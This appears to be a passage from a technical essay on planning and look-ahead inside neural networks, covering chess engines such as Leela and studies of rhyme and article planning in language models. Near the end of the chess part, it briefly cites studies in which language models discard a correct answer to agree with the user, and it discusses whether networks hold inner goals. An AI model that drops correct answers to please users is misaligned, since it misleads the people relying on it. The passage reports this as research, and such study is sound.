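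To play, the program runs the network once for each legal move and picks the move with the highest expected value. It can't rely on memorized positions, because only 1.33 percent of the test puzzles started from a position in the training data. The table shows ratings from a tournament among the programs and the share of 10,000 puzzles that each solved.

| Player | Rating | Puzzles solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
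| Transformer, 9 million parameters | 2025 | 88.9 |
| Transformer, 136 million | 2259 | 94.5 |
| Transformer, 270 million | 2299 | 95.4 |
| AlphaZero, network only | 1777 | 56.1 |
| AlphaZero, 400 search simulations | 2470 | 95.6 |
| Leela Chess Zero, network only | 2292 | 88.6 |
| Leela Chess Zero, 400 search simulations | 2858 | 99.6 |
| Stockfish 16, 50 ms per legal move | 2711 | 99.8 |

These are Elo ratings, on which a player who leads by d points should score

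1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

per game, with a draw counting as half. Stockfish leads the largest transformer by 412 points, so it should score about 91 percent against it. Ruoss and colleagues conclude that a transformer can absorb a good approximation of Stockfish's search but not a perfect one, and they don't know whether larger networks would close the gap. Against people on Lichess, the largest network reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level. Against other programs it reached only 2299, perhaps because programs punish its occasional tactical mistakes more severely and don't resign lost games.

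The transformers get a little outside help, because running the network once per legal move amounts to comparing about thirty candidates one step deep. The researchers also trained small networks to predict Stockfish's best move directly. These solved 65.7 percent of a smaller set of puzzles, compared with 83.3 percent for networks that scored each move. Some of the difference came from the amount of data, since each position gives one best move but about thirty scores. With equal numbers of examples, the direct networks were still about 250 rating points weaker. Ruoss and colleagues suspect that a network learns less if it is trained only on the best moves. The one-step comparison may help too. Leela's rating is 2418 when its network evaluates the position after each legal move, and 2292 when the network picks a move directly.

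### Parameters against search

Leela and AlphaZero combine a network with a search. The network has a policy output, which gives each legal move a probability, and a value output, which predicts the result of the game. The search starts from the current position many times. At each position along the way it follows the move with the highest

Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n),

where Q is the average value found below that move so far, P is the probability from the policy output, N is the number of visits to all moves in the position, n is the number of visits to this move, and c sets how much the search explores. When it reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the search adds the result to the averages along the path. After the last simulation, the program plays the move with the most visits.

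This rule lets the search correct a poor initial estimate of a move. Suppose a position has had 100 visits. A move with P = 0.6 and 90 visits has a bonus of 0.07c, whereas a move with P = 0.05 and no visits has a bonus of 0.5c. The search will soon try the unlikely move, and it will keep returning to that move if its value turns out to be high.

Searching with 400 simulations per move added 566 points for Leela and 693 for AlphaZero, with no change to their parameters. Among the transformers, the 270-million-parameter model scored 274 points higher than the 9-million-parameter one. That 30-fold increase is 4.9 doublings, so each doubling added about 56 points on average. At that rate, matching Leela's gain from search would take about 1,100 times as many parameters, and matching AlphaZero's would take more than 5,000 times as many.

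The advantage of search looks much smaller when measured by computation. In 400 simulations the network runs up to 400 times, or 8.6 doublings of computation, so search gained about 65 points per doubling in Leela and 80 in AlphaZero. A transformer with thirty times the parameters needs roughly thirty times the arithmetic, so its gain of 56 points per doubling is not much smaller. Measured time rose less than 400-fold, probably because hardware can evaluate several positions together. Leela's average time per move rose from 4.3 to 116.1 milliseconds and AlphaZero's from 4.5 to 293.1.

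These figures are only a rough measure of the trade-off. Ruoss and colleagues warn that comparing the engines directly "comes with a lot of caveats", and they consider some conclusions safe only within their own family of models. Leela and AlphaZero learned by playing against themselves and receive earlier moves as input, while the transformers learned from Stockfish and receive little more than the current position. Even among the transformers, returns to size may be falling. The last doubling, from 136 to 270 million parameters, gained only 40 rating points, though each rating is uncertain by about 15.

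Leela's external search can run the same 15 layers up to 400 times per move, for 6,000 layers of computation, without adding any weights. A search inside the network couldn't reuse layers this way, because a single forward pass runs 15 layers once, each with its own weights. Ruoss and colleagues tested whether more layers help when the total number of parameters stays fixed, since deeper networks could carry out more steps of a search-like computation. Networks with 8, 16 and 32 layers solved 79.5, 81.3 and 79.5 percent of the puzzles. Networks with two and four layers did much worse, though oddly the two-layer network beat the four-layer one. Some depth clearly helps, but these results can't show what the added layers compute.

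### Three tests for look-ahead in Leela

Jenner and colleagues studied the internals of Leela's network, without the external search. The network is a good subject because it is a log-loss predictor of search results. For each position in its training games, a search had divided its visits among the legal moves, and the policy output was trained with cross-entropy loss to predict each move's share of the visits. The network has about 100 million parameters (published counts are 95 and 109 million).

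Leela's network is a transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a token. It scores a move using only the final internal values at the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network might also store information about future moves on the squares involved in those moves.

The experiment required positions that are hard to judge at a glance. These came from 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning move. A puzzle qualified only if Leela's network gave at least 50 percent probability to every move the player has to find, while a tiny version with 390,000 parameters gave none of them more than 10 percent. The tiny network also had to give the opponent's reply a high probability. About 22,500 puzzles qualified. In one, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a pawn takes it, and a rook gives checkmate on h4, which is the third move if each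 side's turn counts as one.

The first test was activation patching. The researchers changed each puzzle slightly, for instance by adding a pawn, so that the winning move no longer worked but the tiny network's output barely changed. They then copied internal values for one square at a time from the altered position into the original. In layer 10, replacing the values on the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds of the correct first move (the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the move's probability) by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. Among the 61 squares other than the altered square and the landing squares of the player's two moves, patching the most influential one in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

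For the second test, Jenner and colleagues cut connections between squares. One attention head in layer 12 often carries information from the third move's square to the first move's square. Setting the entry for that connection to zero, out of about 1.5 million attention entries in the network, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 entries to zero together had a much smaller effect.

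The network also has 78 attention heads, out of 360, that connect squares a knight, bishop or rook could move between. If the third move is a rook move to h4, the rook heads could carry information about what a rook there attacks. In puzzles that continued beyond the third move, blocking this information lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60 percent of cases. Blocking heads for the wrong kind of piece, or blocking information from a random square, had little effect.

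The third test used a probe that was given the square of the first move and predicted the third move from the network's internal values with 92 percent accuracy. The same kind of probe reached 15 percent on a copy of the network with random parameters.

The probe shows that the network contains information about a later move, and the interventions show that its current output depends on that information, so the network does look ahead. This may require only modestly more parameters, since the heads for knights, bishops and rooks probably also help the network detect what is under attack now.

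The result covers only positions chosen because they seem to require look-ahead. The selection also favored sacrifices. In 83 percent of the selected puzzles, the opponent captures on the square where the first move landed, compared with 47 percent before filtering. In the other puzzles, the effects were weaker and the single attention entry mattered less than the remaining 4,095. Jenner and colleagues studied one line of play per puzzle and did not test whether the network compares lines.

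### Longer lines and alternatives

Cruz looked for later moves and for a second line. In puzzles seven moves long (four by the player and three by the opponent), probes found the seventh move's square more often than in a random network, but their accuracy was low. Patching the fifth move's square affected the first move in most types of puzzle, strongly in some and hardly at all in others.

The mechanism seems to respond to a pattern of squares, wherever in the line it occurs. The head in layer 12 reacts strongly when a piece lands on a square, the opponent captures there, and the player's next move lands elsewhere, whether these are moves one to three or three to five. This suggests a reusable rule, but a limited one, since the head is more important in lines that end in checkmate, while a neighboring head is more important in other lines.

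The network also seems to handle several moves in parallel, since the head can carry information directly from the fifth move's square to the first move's square. If the network instead updated the whole board after each of seven moves in turn, it would have about two layers for each update.

To test whether the network looks ahead along alternative lines, Cruz collected 609 puzzles with two good lines, where the network gave each line a probability of about one half. Damaging the information on the square of one line's third move often made the network more likely to start the other line. The network had therefore used information about later moves in both lines.

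This is closer to search than look-ahead along a single line is, but it doesn't show that the network compares the lines internally. A network's probabilities must add up to one, so anything that lowers the score of one move raises the probability of the others. The network could have scored each line separately, with the scores compared only when they were converted to probabilities. The attention head also seemed to process the two lines independently. Nobody has found an internal criterion by which the network ranks the lines and then revises or drops one. Cruz says the experiments can't determine whether the behavior is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

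### Solutions lost in the last layer

A chess network's look-ahead can find the winning move even when the network plays a different one. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* studies this by reading a move from every layer of Leela's network. For each layer, it sets the contributions of all later layers to zero and passes the result to the policy output. Playing strength measured this way rises from about 1,000 a third of the way through the network to 1,670 one layer before the end and 2,268 at the end.

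The researchers call a puzzle forgotten if a middle layer ranks the correct move first but the final output doesn't. Using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 that the network solved. They kept a forgotten puzzle only if the network could complete the combination after the first move, meaning it assigned more than 50 percent probability to each of the player's later moves once the correct earlier moves were on the board.

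About 87 percent of the forgotten solutions involve a sacrifice and nearly half end in checkmate, yet the network chooses a quiet move in 68 percent of cases. However, when the researchers played each move and had the network evaluate the resulting position, its value output gave the correct move the better winning chances in 97 percent of the puzzles.

A middle layer may get the right move by luck. Middle layers play badly and favor aggressive moves. More than three quarters of the forgotten solutions are checks, and a similar share are captures, so a crude preference for such moves would sometimes produce the right answer. To check this, the researchers repeated the three tests for look-ahead and found that it was still working. The third move's square again had an unusually large effect, and zeroing the single attention entry again lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth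 of the puzzles. Probes identified the third move with up to 79 percent accuracy, compared with 90 percent in solved puzzles.

How much look-ahead contributes to each middle-layer solution is less certain. Cutting the attention entry removed the correct move from first place in 29.9 percent of the puzzles where patching had detected look-ahead and the next-to-last layer had ranked that move first. In the rest, other connections may have carried the same information, or simpler rules may have been enough.

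The training objective does not explain the forgetting. The researchers took each forgotten puzzle and ran the same search that had produced Leela's training data, with the original settings. On average, the search made 93.1 percent of its visits to the correct move, and it ranked that move first in 99.4 percent of the puzzles. If these positions had been in the training data, log loss would have rewarded predicting the correct move.

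To find out what overrides the solution, the researchers used hand-written measures from an older version of Stockfish, such as king safety and threats. For each layer they calculated

Σ (probability of move m) × (change in the measure caused by m),

summed over the legal moves. Later layers increasingly favored moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats, and gave less weight to attack. The researchers then looked for the direction in the network's internal values that corresponds to reducing the opponent's threats, and pushed the values the other way just before the last layer. On 10,000 general puzzles, this raised the share solved from 88.6 to about 92.4 percent, with 519 puzzles gained and 129 lost. The same setting recovered 71.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles that hadn't been used to choose it. Random directions did far less.

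This is good evidence that a learned preference for safe play contributes to the errors. It doesn't show that every recovered answer had been calculated and then suppressed, because the push also solved 34.4 percent of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before. A generally bolder network will do better on puzzles, because the winning move is often a sacrifice. The researchers acknowledge that they can't describe precisely how the network implements the preference, and that they ran the causal tests on only one network, though forgotten puzzles occur in other Leela networks too.

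### Why a useful rule can override a correct calculation

The final layer improves the network's move predictions far more than it worsens them. The table gives the average cross-entropy, in nats, between the training target and the predictions read from the last two layers.

| Move probabilities read from | Forgotten puzzles | Solved puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Next-to-last layer | 1.716 | 1.026 |
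| Final layer | 2.223 | 0.523 |

The final layer raises the loss by 0.507 nats on a forgotten puzzle and lowers it by 0.503 on a solved one, so it lowers the average loss as long as forgotten puzzles make up less than about half of the mixture. They make up 27 percent of the researchers' two collections combined, so the final layer lowers the loss there by about 0.23 nats on average. It should help even more in ordinary games, since most positions contain no winning sacrifice.

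A network could do better still by ignoring the preference for safety whenever its look-ahead is right. But it has no separate check on whether its look-ahead is right, and a few layers of calculation can easily miss a defense. Suppose a tempting sacrifice wins in 2 percent of positions. Suppose also that the network's look-ahead approves 90 percent of the winning sacrifices and, by mistake, 5 percent of the losing ones. The probability that an approved sacrifice wins is

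(0.02 × 0.9) / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.05) = 0.27.

If the network has to divide its probability between a quiet move and a sacrifice its look-ahead approves, log loss is lowest when it gives the sacrifice 27 percent, for an average loss of 0.58 nats. A network that followed its look-ahead and gave the sacrifice 90 percent would average 1.71 nats. The better predictor will therefore rank the quiet move first even in positions where the look-ahead was correct, and there it looks as if the network found the solution and then discarded it.

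The numbers in this example are invented, and the override in Leela may be cruder. The researchers' interpretation is that the preference could apply too broadly because such positions were rare in training. In either case, log loss rewards weighing a calculation against experience, and the best weight depends on how often each has been right in training.

External search changes that balance. The next table shows how often the full program finds the first move of a forgotten puzzle when the search takes its initial probabilities from each layer. The search budget is measured in nodes, roughly the number of positions in the search tree.

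| Probabilities from | 1 node | 8 | 32 | 128 | 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final layer | 0.0% | 53.7% | 78.3% | 92.0% | 99.1% |
| Next-to-last layer | 43.7% | 75.3% | 86.4% | 94.8% | 99.3% |

On the solved puzzles, the next-to-last layer finds the solution to 76.7 percent with one node, 98.6 percent with eight and 99.6 percent with 32. The last layer's bias toward safer moves therefore helps mainly when the network must choose a move without searching, since riskier suggestions do little harm when a search can check them.

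### What carries over to language models

Leela shows that gradient descent on log loss can build look-ahead into a network of about 100 million parameters, even in a domain where simpler rules work fairly well. Jenner and colleagues call this an existence proof and say it allows no immediate conclusions about language models. They also suspect that chess favors look-ahead unusually strongly.

Several differences make the same result less likely in language models. Leela receives the whole board as input, with a token for every square, whereas a language model has to reconstruct the board from a list of moves. Leela's training target comes from a search, whereas most of a language model's training text comes from people, who often don't look far ahead. Leela can also use all its capacity for chess.

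A language model may still have room for a fair amount of chess. By the Chinchilla estimate, a network of 70 billion parameters could justifiably devote about 25 million to chess, even if chess games are rare in its training data. The smallest transformer in the experiments by Ruoss and colleagues has only 9 million. They also tested GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a general language model from OpenAI, which solved 66.5 percent of the puzzles and reached a rating of 1755 against programs on Lichess, compared with 2054 for the small transformer. These results are respectable for a model trained mostly on other things, but they don't show whether it looks ahead. The evidence that language models look ahead comes from other tasks, such as rhyming.

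Overriding may carry over to language models more easily than look-ahead, because it requires only a calculation and a competing habit. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* cites studies of language models in which the middle layers contain a correct answer and later layers replace it, because the prompt included false examples or the model tends to agree with the user. The researchers argue that a model without an external search has nothing to correct such errors. Reasoning models explore many written chains of thought during training, but they find a correct chain only as often as their existing habits produce one. Leela's search, by contrast, can raise an unlikely move to first place because it passes the values of later positions back up the tree.

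So finding a planning mechanism inside a language model wouldn't be enough to predict what the model does. If the model didn't act as though it had a plan, that would also be weak evidence that it had none.

### Does Leela's network want to win?

Leela looks ahead for whichever side is to move. Its input labels pieces as the player's or the opponent's rather than White's or Black's, and the board is oriented to match. During a search, the same network suggests White's best move in one position and Black's best reply in the next. Any goal it computes with is therefore part of the task's input, like the aims of Ruth and her landlord when a model predicts their emails in turn.

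The forgotten puzzles also fit poorly with an inner agent that aims to win, because such an agent should play a checkmate in two once it has found one. Leela's network often finds the checkmate in its middle layers, and its value output prefers the resulting position, but it still recommends a quiet move. This evidence isn't conclusive, since people who want to win also distrust their calculations and play safe. But a preference for quiet moves that comes from training statistics explains the errors without assuming that the network aims to win.

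Ruoss and colleagues describe another failure of this kind. When their transformers are winning easily, many moves fall into the highest of the 128 value ranges, and the program chooses among them almost at random. It may start one forced checkmate, switch to another on the next turn and eventually draw the game. For games on Lichess, the researchers had to add a rule that lets Stockfish choose in such positions. All of these moves rate highly on the measure the network learned to predict, but the program keeps no plan from one turn to the next, and training with log loss on single positions did not require one.

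None of these experiments tested for an aim beyond the game, such as one concerning the network's own accuracy. Jenner and colleagues suggest that networks like Leela could serve as test beds for the risks of learned optimization. To use them that way, researchers would first have to find the criterion the network uses to rank lines of play, and then check whether it ever uses that criterion for anything except choosing a move.

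## Rhyme and word choice: planning inside language models

Most words in ordinary text depend far more on earlier words than on later ones, unlike the best move in chess, which often depends on moves several turns away. But a writer who has to end a line with a rhyme, or who has a particular noun in mind, chooses earlier words to fit. A network that predicts such text could lower its loss by working out the later word first. However, log loss scores each prediction only against the next token, so it isn't obvious why training would produce computation that helps several words later.

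### How the loss on a later token trains earlier computation

Suppose a poem begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the next line rhymes with it. When a transformer reaches the end of the second line, attention lets it use internal values it computed at "grab it". If those values already include suitable rhymes, the last word is easier to predict. Gradient descent traces the loss on that word back through the attention layers and makes the computation at "grab it" more useful for predicting it, even if the rhymes don't help predict the line break right after "grab it".

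A transformer uses the same parameters at every position, so its training signal is a sum over positions. Each position i contributes

(effect of its computation on the loss at i) + Σ (effect of its computation on the loss at j), summed over all later positions j.

The two parts can conflict because every position has the same number of layers, and capacity used to prepare for later tokens isn't available for the present one.

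Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, give two explanations for why a model computes values that help later predictions. In *pre-caching*, the network computes something of no use for the next token because a later prediction will need it. Under the *breadcrumbs* explanation, it computes only what helps predict the next token, and the results happen to help later as well. The two can be hard to tell apart. The online essay *How LLMs are and are not myopic* describes a model that retrieves the location of the Eiffel Tower as soon as it reads the name, although the next word is almost certainly "is". This looks like pre-caching, but the next word is sometimes "in", so the lookup may also help predict the next word.

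To separate the two explanations, Wu and colleagues used *myopic training*, which removes the second part of the training signal. The network can still read values from earlier positions, but later losses have not shaped how it computes them, so any help those values give is breadcrumbs. The myopia gap, the increase in loss compared with ordinary training, measures how much pre-caching helps.

They first built a task that requires pre-caching. At each position, a two-layer network reads a random number x and the result of a weighted coin flip. The right answer is x on tails and the sum of sin(10x) over the ten previous numbers on heads. An efficient network computes one sine in advance at each position and adds up ten of them when the coin shows heads. A network that doesn't compute them in advance has to compute all ten in its last layer. When heads came up 1 percent of the time, any given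 sine had a 90 percent chance of never being needed, but the ordinary network computed it anyway. Its error was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic network and 1.26 for always answering zero.

The gap was much smaller on ordinary text. Wu and colleagues trained networks with the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 architecture on 4.6 million short passages. The ordinary network had a loss of 3.28 nats per token and the myopic one 3.40, while a network that couldn't read earlier positions at all had 5.33. Myopic training removed only about 6 percent of the benefit of context. The myopic network predicted better than the ordinary one at the start of a text, when there was little earlier computation to draw on, and worse later. The researchers conclude that breadcrumbs explain most of what small language models carry forward. Still, by the Chinchilla estimate, which comes from different text, a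 network of this size would need about two thirds more parameters to lower its loss by 0.12 nats.

Ordinary networks seem to lose little accuracy on the current token by preparing for later ones. The researchers trained another network to predict only the current token, taking its values for earlier tokens from the trained ordinary network. This network had no need to prepare for later tokens, and its loss was 3.26 nats, only 0.02 lower than the ordinary network's.

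When they repeated the comparison on Pythia models of 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the myopia gap grew with model size. These models had already had ordinary pre-training, so some of the gap may reflect the difficulty of retraining them. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* reports the same trend from informal experiments but gives no figures.

If preparing for later tokens and predicting the next one compete for capacity, separating them should lower the loss. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (Monea, Godey and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a network that runs two computations per token, one to make the prediction and one to produce the values that all later positions can read. With equal parameter counts, this lowered the loss by 0.042 nats at 53 million parameters and by 0.068 nats at 1.7 billion. Much of the gain came from the extra computation, because control networks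 that had it without the separation also improved, by 0.021 to 0.048 nats. The separation itself lowered the loss by about 0.02 nats at every size. By the Chinchilla estimate, the largest network would need about 20 percent more parameters to get the same reduction. This is good evidence that the two roles compete, and that log loss rewards preparation strongly enough to take capacity from the present prediction.

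### Features the next token doesn't need

A network can also contain a feature with no immediate use because it reuses its parameters across positions. If gradient descent builds the feature for positions where it helps, the same parameters will compute it at other positions. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, call this circuit sharing. They measured how much circuit sharing contributes to a feature during training, compared with pre-caching and with the direct signal from the next token.

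They applied the method to a network trained on Othello, where some squares don't affect which moves are legal next. The direct signal did not detectably contribute to the network's record of these squares. Pre-caching contributed a little, and circuit sharing the most. The network also recorded these squares less accurately than the ones that affected the next legal moves. A nearly complete record of the board is therefore weak evidence that the network is preparing for later moves.

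In tiny language models trained on children's stories, myopic training raised the loss from 2.53 to 3.29 nats, a far larger increase than in GPT-2. Some of this difference may come from how the researchers blocked the training signal from later losses. Wu and colleagues still let later losses train the weights that turn earlier values into keys and values for attention, whereas Rofin and colleagues describe a method that blocks this too. Probes identified parts of speech about equally well in myopic and ordinary networks, so simple grammar doesn't seem to need pre-caching. But pre-caching helped the ordinary network learn how far into a story a passage was.

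Rofin and colleagues also examined Gemma 2 2B, an open language model from Google. For each feature, they compared how much removing it changed the next prediction with how much it changed later ones. They then trained a linear map to predict tokens several positions ahead from the model's internal values. The map relied less on features that mainly affect later predictions than on features that help predict the next token. They call this strong evidence for breadcrumbs, but it is a correlation over general text and would barely reflect a mechanism that operates only in rhyming verse.

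How much a model prepares for later tokens may depend on how much the task requires it. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measured how much information a model's computation before its first output contains about the tokens it will produce. On one synthetic task, this information decreased steadily for tokens further ahead. It stayed high for distant tokens on another task, where working backward from the end helps, even in models trained only to predict the next token.

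### Preparing for later text without steering it

A network can prepare for later tokens without choosing outputs that make them easier to predict. Suppose Ruth's next email to her landlord is equally likely to begin with "Fine" or "Attached". The rest of the email has a total loss of 5 nats if it is the short reply that follows "Fine", and 60 nats if it is the long letter that follows "Attached". A predictor that chose outputs to minimize its future loss would favor "Fine". But in pre-training the emails already exist, so raising the probability of "Fine" above 50 percent would not change what follows. It would increase the average loss on the first word and leave the average loss on the rest at 32.5 nats.

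*How LLMs are and are not myopic* calls pre-training on human text "consequence-blind" for this reason. A reader's comment on the essay illustrates the point with a network that reads the number 10 and has to predict the tenth Fibonacci number, 55, and then the eleventh, 89. Suppose the part that makes the second prediction is too small to work out 89 from scratch. The part that makes the first prediction could help by outputting 55.0000000000034, whose last digits give the ninth Fibonacci number, 34, since 34 + 55 = 89. Pre-training never rewards this, because the second part receives the true text, 55, and the extra digits make the first prediction worse. But pre-training does reward passing the 34 through internal values that both parts share.

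The argument is weaker for a model trained on text written by language models, because that text may be related to its own predictions. It doesn't apply to reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs, where an early word can change the reward for the whole answer. And as the essay acknowledges, a model may be inclined to steer the text even if its training never rewarded steering.

### Forward and backward planning

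Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set two conditions for planning inside a network. The first, *forward planning*, is that an internal representation of a later word or concept causes the network to produce it. The second, *backward planning*, is that the same representation also causes the network to produce earlier words that lead up to it. For example, a model may represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "The capital of Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from saying "Austin" later. This would be forward planning only, because the model would say "is" next whether or not it knew the capital.

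English articles provide a simple case of backward planning. After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model that expects "accountant" should predict "an". If the noun directly follows the article, then

P("an") = Σ P(noun), summed over nouns that begin with a vowel sound.

A model that gives "accountant" 70 percent and "bookkeeper" 30 percent should therefore give "an" 70 percent. If "an" comes next, the model's loss is 0.36 nats. The loss is 1.90 nats for a model that uses only the overall frequency of "an" among such articles, say 15 percent. In this case, log loss on the next token rewards predicting a later word.

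### The rhyme in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The best-known evidence of planning in a language model comes from Lindsey and colleagues, who studied Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they gave it a line about a carrot that ended in "grab it", it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A feature is a component of the model's internal activity that usually stands for a recognizable concept. Features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model began the second line. The researchers had expected the model to improvise until it reached the last word and then choose one that fit both the rhyme and the meaning.

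The researchers then changed these features at the line break. Suppressing "rabbit" made the model much more likely to end the line with "habit". Injecting a "green" feature from another poem made it end with "green", although that doesn't rhyme. The same changes at other tokens had no effect.

The planned word also influenced the words before it. The researchers traced what had led to "like" and found that the "rabbit" features had strengthened features for comparisons. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote that the hunger "was a powerful habit", without a comparison. This meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions.

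To test how general the effect was, Lindsey and colleagues injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems. The line ended with the injected word in 70 percent of cases. This figure measures forward planning, though a line can end with the injected word without leading up to it well. One of their examples, "Upon the meadow's verdant green", leads up to its last word, but "who tried to be helpful and green" hardly does.

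The researchers found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. Their method may have missed such features in the rest, or the model may not always plan. Training after pre-training may also have contributed to the planning mechanism, as it may have to Haiku's arithmetic.

### Rhymes and articles in open models

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, looked for the same behavior in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, including both base models and versions further trained to follow instructions. For each pair of rhyme sounds, they averaged a model's internal values at the end of lines with each sound and took the difference. They then added 1.5 times this difference at a single token of a new first line. Given a first line ending in "a bird's wing", Gemma 2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing" without steering, and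 "Soaring above bathed in a golden light" when steered toward words that rhyme with "light".

To check for backward planning, Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model supply that word again. If the remaining words lead up to the rhyme, the model should often produce it even when nothing in the prompt shows that the line came from a poem. All the models did so more often than chance. In a second task, steering the model at a question mark toward an answer that begins with a consonant made it use "an" less and "a" more. They conclude that implicit planning is universal in these models, though weaker in small ones.

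Hanna and Ameisen reached a more cautious conclusion from the Qwen-3 family. They tested models on sentences where a small word must agree with a later one, such as the "an" in "an accountant". Only models with at least 14 billion parameters succeeded consistently, while those with 0.6 and 1.7 billion always chose "a". Smaller models sometimes failed even when they could predict the later word. For example, they could calculate that one dog was left and still write "there are 1 dog".

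The researchers found features for the planned noun inside the models. Removing these features made the 14-billion-parameter model worse at choosing "an", and strengthening them fivefold corrected many errors in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. Neither change had much effect when the right answer was "a", probably because "a" is the default. The effects were also much weaker when the researchers froze the model's other features, which suggests that the noun features act partly through intermediate features for the article. Experiments on Spanish articles were less successful.

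In couplets, by contrast, Qwen-3 models usually began the second line with little sign of a plan. Near its end, features that detect the end of a line caused the model to retrieve the sound it needed from the first line. When Hanna and Ameisen changed the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the larger models switched to the new rhyme up to about 40 percent of the time. These models normally rhymed correctly about 60 percent of the time, so this is reasonable evidence of forward planning. The words before the rhyme changed too, but they didn't make the new rhyme any more likely than the original words did, so the researchers found no strong backward planning. In a few cases, the largest model seemed to plan a short phrase, such as "in the night".

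*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) studied where language models hold information about a coming rhyme and whether they use it there. It tested models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, probes could predict the coming rhyme much better from the line break than from the words that followed. But when the researchers replaced the internal values at the line break with those from a poem with a different rhyme, only Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme, in up to 63 percent of samples. The other models responded to changes at the rhyme word and hardly at all to changes at the line break.

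In Gemma-3-27B, a few attention heads around layer 30 move rhyme information from the last word to the line break. Changing the information in five of these heads produced a switch in 57 percent of samples, nearly the full effect. Ma and Rui used only five pairs of poems for these tests, so the percentages are uncertain. A version of Maar and colleagues' steering method, with far more examples, gave the same contrast between the largest models of the three families.

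### Why the results differ

| Study | Models | Training beyond pre-training | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Yes | Forward and backward planning at the line break |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 open models, 1–32 billion parameters | Some models | Both kinds in all models, usually by steering at the rhyme word |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, 0.6–14 billion | Yes, in the main experiments | Both kinds for articles, reliable at 14 billion; only forward planning in couplets |
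| Ma and Rui | Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3, up to 70 billion | Not specified | Line break matters only in Gemma-3-27B |

Much of the disagreement concerns where in the text the researchers intervened. Steering at the last word of the first line is a little like replacing that word, so it will affect even a model that doesn't plan ahead and only retrieves "wing" when producing the rhyme. Maar and colleagues got a clear effect from steering at the line break only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. Ma and Rui's results are consistent with this, since they didn't test the Gemma 2 family.

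The studies also use different tests for backward planning. Maar and colleagues accept a line as evidence if it makes the right group of rhymes more likely than chance. A model could do this by checking the earlier rhyme word each time it chooses a word, without choosing the line's ending in advance. Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the new rhyme was more likely after the new wording than after the old. But they kept steering the model toward the new rhyme during this comparison, which could have hidden a small contribution from the wording.

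A transformer can often rhyme by looking back, because the earlier rhyme word remains available through attention. Storing a plan at the line break helps mainly when the network needs several layers to turn that word into candidate rhymes, since later positions can then start from those candidates.

The base models that Maar and colleagues tested are the most relevant to log loss. Steering worked in these models too, including at the line break in both of the Gemma models that responded there. Instruction-tuned versions usually scored higher, so further training may strengthen planning, but planning doesn't require it. Ma and Rui's results are harder to use as evidence about log loss because at least one of their models, Qwen3-32B, must have had further training. Maar and colleagues note that no base version of it is openly available.

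### What the growth with scale suggests

Planning and pre-caching both become more common in larger models, but the mechanisms found so far don't look like parts of a general planner. Hanna and Ameisen found different mechanisms for articles and couplets in the same Qwen-3 models, and Maar and colleagues found that Gemma 2 9B uses different attention heads for rhymes and for answers to questions. A single planner that takes any goal as input would probably have improved on all these tasks together. The increase in planning with model size therefore may not mean that a general planner will replace direct rules once networks are large enough.

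Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models learn to plan only where it lowers the loss enough, and only after exhausting simpler ways to lower it. A calculation with invented frequencies shows how much the incentives can differ. Suppose one token in 40 is "a" or "an", and anticipating the noun lowers the loss on those tokens by an average of 0.05 nats. By the Chinchilla estimate, this would justify devoting 2.5 percent of a 14-billion-parameter network to the task, or 350 million parameters. Suppose also that one token in 100,000 ends a rhyming line, and that knowing the required sound lowers the loss there by 3 nats. This would justify about 8 million parameters, but the network can get the same reduction by looking up the sound just before the rhyme. If backward planning also lowers the loss by 0.02 nats on each of the seven words before the rhyme, it justifies only about 400,000 more parameters.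 With incentives like these, gradient descent would build a lookup near the end of the line before it built a plan at the beginning, which is roughly what Hanna and Ameisen found in Qwen-3.

Larger networks have room for mechanisms with rarer uses, so planning should increase somewhat with size even if each mechanism is narrow. Size isn't the only factor, since Llama-3.1-70B doesn't use the line break and the much smaller Gemma-3-27B does. Hanna and Ameisen expect pre-training to put limited pressure on models to plan, because the next word in the training text is always the correct one, whatever the model predicted. If the network fails to predict "an", it still reads "an" before it has to predict "accountant". In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own text and has to continue from its mistaken "a", so this training could put more pressure on it to plan.

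We can't tell from these studies whether a more general planner appears in much larger models or on harder tasks. Hanna and Ameisen chose simple tasks because models of up to 14 billion parameters do poorly on complex ones.

### Planning without an aim

One objection to calling any of this planning is that good prediction already requires it. The formula for "an" adds up the probabilities of later nouns, and the same reasoning works for rhymes:

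P("like") = Σ P(last word) × P("like", given that last word), summed over possible last words.

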